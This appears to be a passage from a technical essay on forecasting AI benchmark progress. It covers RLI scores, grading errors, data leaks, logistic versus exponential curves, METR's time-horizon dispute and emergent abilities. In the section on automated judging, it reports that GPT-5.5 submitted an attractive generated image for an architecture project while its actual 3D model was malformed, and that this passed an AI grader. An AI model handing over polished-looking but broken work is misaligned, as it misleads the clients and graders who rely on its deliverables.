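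Part of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% may therefore reflect better elicitation, meaning more effort spent on getting a model's best performance. This effect hasn't been measured directly, because no human-judged scores have been published for the same model under both the old and new setups. But the existing scores suggest an upper limit. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects under the old setup, and its successor Opus 4.8 completed 20 under the new one. If Opus 4.6 is no better than Opus 4.8, the new setup would have raised its score to about 20 at most. The rest of the rise, from 20 to 38, is the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both tested in July, though Fable 5 had three times the dollar budget. On that assumption, the setup changes shared by both July models explain at most about half of the rise on a logarithmic scale, give or take sampling error.

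The real share is probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 presumably improved on Opus 4.6 and an earlier round of setup upgrades had done little. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 completed only 9 projects even after RLI's setup had gained more software and a considerably longer time limit. Running Opus 4.6 again with the July setup would settle much of the question. At $50 per project, the model would cost at most $12,000, and judging would take about 140 hours at the pace of the launch evaluations.

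The table shows how different choices change RLI's doubling time over the 251 days from launch to the July update. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Series | Projects | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 6 to 38 | 94 days |
| Average of all models in the round | 4.2 to 24.3 | 99 days |
| Runner-up | 5 to 20 | 126 days |
| Anthropic's best model | 5 to 38 | 86 days |
| OpenAI's best model | 4 to 15 | 132 days |
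| Record, if the July setup had raised the launch score by half | 9 to 38 | 121 days |
| Record, if the July setup had doubled the launch score | 12 to 38 | 151 days |

All of these doubling times fall within the 65 to 173 days that sampling error allows for the record. Expanding RLI to ten thousand projects would shrink the sampling error, but the differences between these doubling times would remain.

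Whether to remove the effect of elicitation depends on the forecast. Someone predicting the official record should leave it in, since developers will keep improving scaffolds. But some of the gains from elicitation can't continue at the same pace. The time limit has already grown 24-fold, and the $150 spending limit is three quarters of the median project's cost with a freelancer, which was $200. With a limit above $200, a model could cost more than the freelancer on half of the projects.

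Fable 5's early score of 16.1% left out the 22 projects that the access restrictions had held up. Counting them as failures gives 14.6%, as The Decoder noted, and counting them all as successes would give 23.8%. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Center's explanation in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Leaving them out should therefore have caused little bias.

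Both official leaderboards now give 15.8%, so that is the figure to use. If the missing projects ran after Anthropic restored access, the final score combines results from two versions of the model. Neither issue changes the slope much, since even a score of 14.6% implies a doubling time of 99 days.

The 41.3% that Anthropic published for Fable 5.2 in November belongs in the same series only if the scaffold, budget and judging matched July's.

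### Grading errors near the floor

Suppose graders wrongly pass a share f of failed attempts and wrongly fail a share m of successful ones. If the true success rate is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a model solves 2% of tasks, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its failures but never rejects a correct solution, the measured score is 3.96%, nearly double the true rate. If the model solves 50% of tasks, the same grader raises the score only to 51%. The error is larger at the 2% rate because the model fails 49 tasks for every one it solves, and the grader could wrongly pass any of those failures.

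A constant false-pass rate makes early growth look slower than it is. If graders wrongly pass 2% of failures and the true success rate doubles from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, the scores are 3.96%, 5.92% and 9.84%, so they rise by only 49% and 66%. Marking successes as failures distorts the trend less. If graders miss a tenth of successes at every date, each score is a tenth too low, but the doubling time stays the same.

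Using three judges per project protects RLI somewhat against wrongly passing bad work. Suppose the 94.4% agreement at launch refers to pairs of judges, nearly all disagreements came from one judge wrongly passing bad work, and the judges erred independently. Then each judge passed about 3% of bad projects, and a majority passed about one in 400. But bad work that looks convincing could fool all three. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that the judges had passed, which takes little work when a model has only six successes. They expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex, so the error rate may change just as scores start to rise.

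Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the model's and the professional's work and decides whether a client would accept the model's. It tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier models, to match the 3.3% of projects that human judges had passed. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
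|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For each of the two new models, the automated judge passed at least 11% of the work that humans had rejected, compared with at most about 3% for the earlier models. Subtracting the old error rate would therefore not have corrected the new scores. A series with human scores for the earlier models and an automated score for Opus 4.8 would show a 5.7-fold rise, whereas human judges found a 2.5-fold rise.

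The Center says this is because judging the work takes the same skill with professional software that the models lack. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which someone would notice only by opening the 3D file.

The automated judge ranked the models much as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). It could help choose which models to put through a full human evaluation, but its percentages do not belong in the series. Automated grading is safer when it only has to check for specific facts, as on APEX-Agents, where Brand and Burnham considered it reasonable.

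### Guessing, leaks and faulty tasks

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If g is the score from guessing and s the observed score, the share of questions the model can really answer is roughly:

(s − g) / (1 − g)

After correcting for guessing on a four-option test, a rise from 27% to 29% is a doubling, from 2.7% to 5.3%. On GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models trained with 10²⁴ operations can reach 42.4%, which corresponds to knowing about 23% of the answers. Their fitted curve has a separate parameter for the lowest score, so it does not have to start from zero. RLI doesn't need this correction, because a model can't produce an acceptable animation by guessing.

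Leaked questions and answers usually make a trend steeper, because later models have more chances to train on them. RLI's makers keep 230 projects private and block websites that show some of the finished work, though Brand and Burnham warn that other sites may host copies. If the published percentages include the ten public projects, as the total of 240 suggests, a model trained on those ten could gain up to 4.2 percentage points, as much as the February record. That can't explain the July record, since at least 28 of Fable 5's 38 successes would still come from private projects.

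New tasks of the same kind can reveal a leak, but the evidence is often ambiguous. Mercor extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, and compared scores on the original public tasks with scores on the extended set. Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 85.2% to 57.8%. The extended set may be harder, but a uniform increase in difficulty would not explain why Fable 5 had the lowest original score of the five models listed and the highest extended one. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated leading models' scores.

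Mercor's comparison also shows why a series should not switch task sets midway. The five models' scores dropped by 13 to 27 points, so no single conversion factor would make the old scores comparable with the new ones. Such a switch can be easy to miss when only the benchmark's version number changes. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6 Astra use Terminal-Bench 4.0, and those results do not continue a series from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Running several older models on the new tasks would address this problem.

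Faulty tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key or a missing file, limit the score a model can reach. If 5% of tasks are impossible, no model can honestly score above 95%. This hardly matters while scores are low, since removing those tasks would raise a score of 2.5% only to 2.6%, but it would raise a score of 90% to 94.7%. When a benchmark's makers remove faulty tasks, a forecaster should recalculate the old scores on the tasks that remain.

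Tasks can also become flawed as they age. Brand and Burnham found two public GDPval tasks that relied on web pages that were no longer available. About 5% of tasks had probably become easier, because they asked for analysis of events, such as the energy market in early 2025, that models can now look up.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

When benchmark makers discard the tasks that a current model solves, they lower that model's first score. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks. The makers run it once, discard the 50 or so tasks it solves, and publish the rest with a score of 0%. If they ran the same model again, it would solve about 5% of the remaining tasks. The next model could therefore score 5% without being any better, and the trend would start with a false jump.

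In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, and the jump is smaller when the discarded tasks are ones the model solves every time. The filter also lowers the score of the model that the makers used, and probably the scores of its close relatives, more than it lowers competitors' scores. Running the model again on the surviving tasks removes the effect of luck in the first run. If that is impossible, the series should start with the first model that was not used to choose the tasks.

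### What to record beside each score

- The model's exact version, and how the testers scored refusals and tasks that passed to another model.
- The dates of release, testing and publication.
- The scaffold and tools, including any critic, and whether the score is the best of several setups.
- The limits on time and spending, and how often the model reached them.
- The number of successes and of tasks attempted, with the treatment of any missing tasks.
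- Who ran the test, who or what graded it, and any estimate of the false-pass rate.
- The version of the task set, the number of public tasks, the score from guessing, and any known faults.
- Whether the makers used this model or a close relative to select the tasks.

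## Choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve

Once a forecaster has a series of comparable scores, they need to choose a curve to extend it. An exponential and a logistic curve that pass through the same two low scores on RLI can reach 90% more than eight months apart.

The logistic curve follows from one assumption about growth. Let y be the success rate, k the growth rate, and L the ceiling, which is the highest score the curve approaches. The speed at which the score rises is then:

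y' = k (1 − y/L) y

A logistic curve follows the equation y' = ky(1 − y/L), where y is the score, L is the ceiling and k is a constant. The factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling that models have yet to reach. With a ceiling of 100% and a score of 2.5%, it is 0.975, so the equation is almost y' = ky, which describes exponential growth. At a score of 50%, the factor is 0.5, so the score grows half as fast as it would under y' = ky.

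To solve the equation, put everything that contains y on one side. The result, dy/(y(1 − y/L)) = k dt, splits into dy/y + dy/(L − y) = k dt. Integrating both sides and raising e to the result gives:

y/(L − y) = y₀/(L − y₀) × e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting score. With a 100% ceiling, the left side is the odds of success, so the logit rises in a straight line with slope k. Solving for y gives the usual form of the curve:

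y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The time t₀ is the inflection point, when the score's growth starts to slow. Growth is proportional to (1 − y/L)y, which is largest at y = L/2, so a logistic curve always has its inflection at half its ceiling.

### How far apart the curves get

Suppose both curves start at 2.5% with the same k, and the logistic has a ceiling of 100%. When the exponential reaches a score E, the logistic is at E/(1 + E − 0.025). The last column of the table shows how many tasks a benchmark would need for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the gap between the curves.

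| Exponential | Logistic | Tasks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 120,000 |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7,000 |
| 20% | 17.0% | 650 |
| 50% | 33.9% | 36 |
| 100% | 50.6% | about 5 |

The larger numbers roughly double for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. All the numbers are calculated as if the forecaster knew the starting score and k exactly, which nobody does. With RLI's 240 projects, a new score is poor evidence for either curve until the exponential reaches about 27% and the logistic about 22%, where the gap between them equals the margin of error.

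In practice, a forecaster fits each curve to the data separately, so the two growth rates differ slightly. An exponential through RLI's records of October 2025 (2.5%) and July 2026 (15.8%) doubles every 94 days. On a logistic through the same two scores, the odds of success double every 87 days. By 14 March 2027, 251 days after the July record, the exponential reaches 100% and the logistic reaches 58%.

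The two curves reach 50% at fairly similar times, the exponential on 9 December 2026 and the logistic on 1 February 2027. They differ more at 90%, which the exponential reaches in late February 2027 and the logistic in early November 2027.

Anthropic's launch score for Fable 5.2 is an early test of the two curves. For 9 November 2026, the exponential predicts 40.0% and the logistic predicts 33.8%; the published score was 41.3%. This is weak evidence for the exponential, because sampling error in the three scores alone gives the logistic forecast a 95% range of about 20% to 51%, and Anthropic's test conditions may have differed from those in July.

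If the November score is comparable, the odds of success doubled every 66 days after July, compared with every 87 days before, while the score's doubling time barely changed. The score can't keep doubling at that rate, because the odds would have to grow faster and faster. Going from 2.5% to 5% roughly doubles the odds, but going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. An exponential curve through the first and latest records reaches 100% on 8 March 2027, when a logistic curve through the same two records is at 67%.

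### Why low scores reveal so little about the ceiling

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the growth rate, the ceiling and the time of the inflection. Low scores help estimate the growth rate but provide almost no information about the other two. If the starting score is known, changing the ceiling L by 1% changes a later score y by at most y/L percent of its value. When the score is a twentieth of the ceiling, that is at most 0.05%.

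For example, take a score that starts at 2.5% and would double to 5% under exponential growth. Over the same period, a logistic curve reaches 4.88% if its ceiling is 100% and 4.76% if its ceiling is 50%, a difference of 0.3 of a project out of 240. The choice of ceiling matters later, when the curve with the 100% ceiling has reached 34% and the one with the 50% ceiling has reached 26%.

The table applies this to RLI. Each curve passes exactly through the records of October 2025 and July 2026.

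| Ceiling | Projects, 5 Feb 2026 | Inflection | Score, 9 Nov 2026 | Score, 14 Mar 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 12.5 | None | 40% | 100% |
| 100% | 12.9 | 1 Feb 2027 | 34% | 58% |
| 80% | 13.0 | 26 Dec 2026 | 33% | 52% |
| 60% | 13.2 | 5 Nov 2026 | 30% | 45% |
| 30% | 14.3 | 25 June 2026 | 24% | 28% |

The record in February was 10 projects. The five curves differ by at most two projects on that date, while chance alone moves such a count by three or four. So in July 2026 a forecaster could not have told from the scores whether RLI had just passed its inflection point or would never have one. The November score exceeded 30%, which ruled out a ceiling at that level.

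Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem is more general. "Sigmoid" is another word for an S-shaped curve. They replace the logistic's 1 − y/L with a general damping function H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling:

y' = k H(y) y

If the curve is logistic, three perfectly accurate scores determine it. But there may be no reason to expect H to be a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), which keeps growth exactly exponential until the score reaches half the ceiling. On a benchmark that followed this rule, curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% would be identical up to 20%, so no number of perfect measurements below that level could distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic anyway will get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will come from the assumed formula rather than the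 data.

### Forecasts that place the slowdown too soon

In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion spreading among individuals and fitted a new logistic curve each time more cases came in. The estimated inflection stayed close to the date of the forecast, moving later each day until the real inflection around day 20, and then settled.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so estimates of the ceiling made too early tend towards twice the current level. Doubling RLI's July 2026 record would have given a ceiling of 32%, which Fable 5.2 passed within about four months.

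A second simulation divided the population into groups of 10% and 90%, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Two quite different settings produced the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverged strongly. The early cases came almost entirely from the small group, so nobody could have made a better forecast from them.

Sandberg and colleagues also describe a sensitivity analysis of a biological growth model, in which early observations depended strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. The reverse was true after the inflection point. This follows from the logistic formula. A small change in the growth rate k alters the score y in proportion to 1 − y/L, which is close to 1 at the start and close to zero at the end, while the effect of the ceiling L grows with y/L.

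Knowing the growth rate helps in estimating a logistic curve's ceiling, though less than one might hope. Another test used five noisy points from before the inflection of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The method had an advantage in this test because it assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. Single estimates were also much less reliable than these averages.

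Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. One paper from July 2020, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October after about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds yearly forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that growth would level off, and United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that declines would slow. All of these forecasts had the trend bending too soon, but they are memorable failures rather than a random sample, so they do not show how often S-curves fail.

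Sandberg and colleagues' simplest advice is not to forecast from S-curves at all. If a forecast is unavoidable, they recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve, especially anything that determines the ceiling independently. A ceiling estimated before the inflection should usually be treated as a lower bound, and an estimated inflection date as the earliest plausible one. They also pass on a suggestion to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling.

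Some forecasters trust a logistic fit once the score has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues are wary of this rule, because it works only if the ceiling is known from other evidence. Benchmarks suit the rule well, since no score can exceed 100%. If the ceiling for RLI is near 100%, scores passed the one-third mark only in November 2026, a year after its launch.

### Other S-shaped curves

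The logistic is one of several S-curves, and nothing about AI progress gives a reason to prefer it. Another is the probit curve, in which the score at time t is Φ(a + bt), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Like the logistic, it is symmetric around 50%, but it approaches 0% and 100% faster.

The Gompertz curve is lopsided, with its inflection at 37% of the ceiling instead of the logistic curve's 50%. Its equation is y' = c y ln(L/y), where y is the score, L is the ceiling and c is a constant. Its percentage growth rate falls from the start. With a 100% ceiling, that rate is half as high at a score of 15.8% as at 2.5%.

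The shape of the S-curve affects forecasts as much as the choice of ceiling does. A probit curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted through RLI's October and July records, gives 30% for November 2026 and 48% for mid-March 2027. A Gompertz curve gives 27% and 40%. The published November score of 41.3% was above both November forecasts and just above 38%, the upper end of the Gompertz curve's 95% range for sampling error. So the Gompertz curve fits this period badly, provided the November test conditions matched July's.

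Forecasters can't use goodness of fit to choose between growth curves while scores are low. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Meade and Islam, who simulated data from known growth processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to identify which process had produced them. An asymmetric curve also often needs a fourth parameter, and three or four records are too few to estimate one.

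### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A benchmark's score is an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. If the odds of success on every task grow at the same constant rate, the success rate on each task follows its own logistic curve, with an early inflection for easy tasks and a late one for hard tasks. The average of these curves is flatter than any one of them. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the benchmark's score takes about one and a half times as long to rise from 10% to 90% as the success rate on any single task does.

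In the extreme case, a model always solves tasks below its level and never solves those above it. Its score is then the share of tasks below its level, and if that level rises steadily, the score over time follows the cumulative distribution of task difficulty. A normal distribution of difficulty produces a probit curve. The shape of the curve can therefore depend as much on which tasks the benchmark's makers collected as on how AI develops.

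Difficulty can also come in clusters. For example, 20% of a benchmark's tasks might be fairly easy and 80% much harder, with the odds of success on a hard task always about a thousand times lower than on an easy one. The table shows the score if the odds on every task double each period.

| Period | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5% | 7.3% | 14% | 19% | 22% | 30% | 49% | 76% |

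At period 6, the score looks like a logistic curve about to level off at 20%. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve at that point would match the past scores very well but miss the second rise, even though AI progress never slowed. Conversely, someone who saw only periods 8 to 12 might conclude that progress had suddenly sped up.

Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about new technologies, whose first users may behave quite differently from the majority. RLI's categories of work could easily contain such clusters. Results for each category would help reveal them, but they would be noisy because each category has so few projects.

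### The dispute over METR's time horizon

Some researchers avoid the 100% limit by measuring progress on a scale that has none. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Length here means how long skilled people take. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the probability of success is a logistic function of the task's length t:

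p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success, p, is 50%, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues used a logistic curve for success on tasks because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and an exponential for the horizon, which need not have a ceiling.

METR tested models released from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, or nearly 12 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, the trend was close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days and a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

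The case for exponential growth rests partly on how well this result held up with other success thresholds, tasks and time periods. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter, but their length doubled every 204 days. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like real work, but the trend was similar and showed no sign of a plateau. The trend from 2023 to 2025, excluding the shortest tasks, also agreed with the one since 2019. On SWE-bench Verified the doubling time was only about 70 days, though Kwa and colleagues suspected that its estimates of human time exaggerated the pace.

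In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that the same kind of data supports a plateau just as well. They fitted a logistic curve, with its ceiling estimated from the data, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the errors are in minutes, as the size of the horizons implies, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 for the exponential.

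That comparison heavily favours the logistic. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, those on the latest models count far more. Missing o3's 110 minutes by a tenth adds 121 to the sum of squared errors, but giving GPT-2 a horizon thirty times too long adds only about 1. The logistic also has one more parameter, which is an advantage because both curves were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons. They say they do not offer a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

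Their more interesting argument is about what might produce exponential growth. They split a model's capability into a base and a multiplier for reasoning, and let each follow its own S-curve. Reasoning here means the step-by-step problem-solving that developers began to train for in 2024. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves that reach their inflection points one after another. Such a product keeps growing long after its first component levels off, but its growth rate falls as each further component levels off, until the product plateaus. On this view, steady exponential growth requires new breakthroughs to keep coming, and extrapolating it assumes that they will. The fit does not show that capability is a product of two such parts, and Ge and colleagues say that this assumption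 still needs testing.

The next model released departed from the curve with the early inflection, so Astral Codex Ten uses that fit as its leading example of a slowdown predicted too soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

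The logistic curve fitted by Ge and colleagues has its inflection in June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, and o3, released that April, had a time horizon of under two hours, so their curve levels off at only a few hours. The original exponential was also too low. Extending o3's 110 minutes at one doubling every 207 days gives about 13 hours by late November 2026.

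The 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not simply continue the old series. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR needed them because, as it had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the earlier set.

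An earlier change of tasks in 2026 also raised the estimated pace. *METR Time Horizons* then estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate does not show that slowdown yet.

The doubling time seems to be more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing a 27-hour horizon by 2.3 still gives almost 12 hours, well above the supposed plateau.

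None of this shows that the exponential will continue. The blog post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data from before the November update, all about equally well. Steady exponential growth reached a time horizon of one working month in September 2028, and a curve with accelerating growth reached it in November 2027. A curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. Ge and colleagues were probably right that the data could not exclude a plateau, even though the plateau they fitted came too soon.

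The same reanalysis illustrates how mixed difficulty flattens a curve. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The reanalysis estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but at 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks of each length lower the average success rate. The size of this effect is disputed. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than shorter.

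### A levelling score and a levelling capability

A benchmark score has to level off as the unsolved tasks run out, whether or not the models keep improving. If the odds of success on RLI double every 87 days, the score takes about nine months to go from 10% to 50%, another nine to reach 90%, and ten more to reach 99%. The score rises by forty percentage points in the first period and only nine in the last, even though the models improve at the same pace throughout.

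A bend in the logits is a better sign of a real slowdown, but it can have other causes, such as faulty tasks that put the ceiling below 100% or a cluster of hard tasks like the one in the example above. Testing the same models on a harder benchmark can help distinguish a real slowdown from these other causes. If the models keep improving there, the first benchmark was running out of tasks that could show their progress.

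Progress can also differ between kinds of work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Newsroom America reports that when models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

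Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores from another index into METR's horizons, which adds error, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. A capability can grow exponentially on one set of tasks and much more slowly on another.

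This distinction also limits an argument for trusting exponentials. Astral Codex Ten proposes that when nobody understands what drives a trend, the best guess is that it will last about as long again as it already has. For AI progress since 2019, this gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance of a change within two. The rule is a reasonable starting point for a capability, but it fails for a benchmark score, because RLI scores have been doubling for a year and can't keep doubling for another. If the rule applies to RLI at all, it applies to growth in the odds.

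### A rule for choosing

For a score that cannot exceed 100%, the default should be a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, or slightly less if some tasks are known to be faulty. This curve is a straight line in logits, fitted with each score weighted by its precision. It never gives an impossible score, and it has only two parameters, which is about as many as a short series can support.

The forecaster should then repeat the fit with several fixed ceilings, such as 60% and 80%, instead of letting the software estimate one. The forecaster needs a reason to use a low ceiling, such as a group of tasks that require tools the models lack. If the forecasts differ widely, the final interval has to reflect that. A probit fit is another check, because it also has two parameters but slows down sooner.

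An exponential is acceptable for short-term forecasts when scores are near zero. While the exponential forecast is below 10%, it exceeds a logistic with the same growth rate and a 100% ceiling by less than a tenth. At 20%, the gap is three percentage points, slightly more than the standard error on a 240-task benchmark, and it widens quickly after that. A score starting at 2.5% can therefore double two or three times, to 10% or 20%, before the exponential becomes unsuitable. This limit falls in proportion to the ceiling, so with a 50% ceiling the exponential is suitable only up to about 10%.

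On RLI, this rule would have meant switching to logits in July 2026, when the record was 15.8%. The exponential then did better for four months. A forecaster can respond by allowing the odds to grow faster, which takes the strong November result into account without predicting a score of 100% by March.

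## Adding information that the headline score leaves out

A model can improve a lot on tasks it still fails without changing its success rate. Forecasters look for this progress by grading work more finely, giving the model many attempts at each task, estimating its ability from other benchmarks, or considering how long the tasks take people. Each approach needs an assumption to turn its result into a success rate, and many forecasting errors come from that assumption.

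### Why small improvements can look sudden

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right independently with probability q completes the task with probability q^20.

| Reliability per step | 50% | 70% | 79% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Raising reliability per step from 79% to 95% makes the model 40 times as likely to finish the task. Going from 50% to 70% is a larger gain in percentage points, but models at those two levels would probably both score zero on 240 such tasks. A grader who checked each step would easily tell them apart.

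If every RLI project were a chain of 20 such steps, the records of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% would correspond to 83%, 91% and 96% reliability per step. The failure rate per step would have roughly halved from the first record to the second, and again from the second to the third. When the failure rate per step halves at regular intervals, the success rate approximately follows the lopsided Gompertz curve. RLI's second halving took only half as long as its first, so that curve fitted the benchmark badly.

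The steps in real projects vary in difficulty, which matters a lot for a forecast. A model might succeed on 2.5% of projects because it gets each of 20 steps right 83% of the time, or because it always gets 19 steps right and gets the last one right 2.5% of the time. If the odds of success double on every step, the score rises to 14.5% in the first case but only to 4.9% in the second. Yet the second model would have earned more partial credit before the improvement, with 95% of its steps right compared with 83% for the first.

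### Partial credit and milestones

To use partial credit, a forecaster should define the milestones before seeing the results and regrade older models by the same rules. Before extrapolating, the forecaster should also find out how partial credit relates to complete success among models that have both. Otherwise, there is no way to tell what a rise in partial credit from 60% to 70% implies for the headline score.

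Milestones can differ greatly in difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) split each of 38 machine-learning competitions from the benchmark MLE-bench into three milestones: a valid submission, a score above the median competitor's, and a medal. They estimated that a valid submission takes people much less time than either of the other two. A model could therefore earn a third of the credit mainly by producing a file in the right format.

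Natural milestones for RLI would be files that open, a complete set of deliverables, and work that a client would accept. Progress on the first two can't continue for long, because it ends once a model always delivers complete, working files. After that, the forecast depends on quality, which is harder to grade in small steps.

### The argument that sudden gains come from the metric

Researchers have argued about hidden progress since large language models began to show "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

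Their model resembles the 20-step example. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the probability q of getting each token right rises smoothly with the language model's size. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then about q^L, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − q), which falls gradually over the whole range.

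"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports arithmetic tests on models from the GPT-3 family. For answers of four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped in the largest models. Scoring the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct showed smooth improvement instead. With more test questions, even the smallest models were sometimes fully correct, so their earlier scores of zero were partly due to the small number of questions.

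A second analysis used BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified on it appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned its highest probability to the correct option. Under the second metric, a model that raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 35% still gets no credit if it gives a wrong option 40%. The Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, reflects that improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to it for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

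Other studies found jumps that remain after switching to continuous measures. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at different points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

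Another objection is that a smooth metric may not measure what people care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that what a metric shows about mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. For example, a client who needs a correct total gains little from an answer with only one wrong digit.

Forecasters need to know whether a finer measure starts to move before the headline score does, but they can leave open whether such jumps are "real". A finer measure moved first in the GPT-3 arithmetic but not on MMLU and C-Eval, so a forecaster should check whether it did so for older models before relying on it. These studies plot performance against model size or training progress, so using them to predict dates requires a further assumption about how fast models will improve.

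The probability that a model gives the right answer is also hard to obtain for open-ended work. A freelance animation has countless acceptable versions, so even a very good model has almost no chance of reproducing the professional's exact file.

### Measuring very small success probabilities

Giving a model many attempts at each task keeps the original definition of success but measures it more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, called their version PassUntil. The model attempts a task until it has succeeded r times, and K is the number of attempts that took. The estimated success probability is:

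r / K

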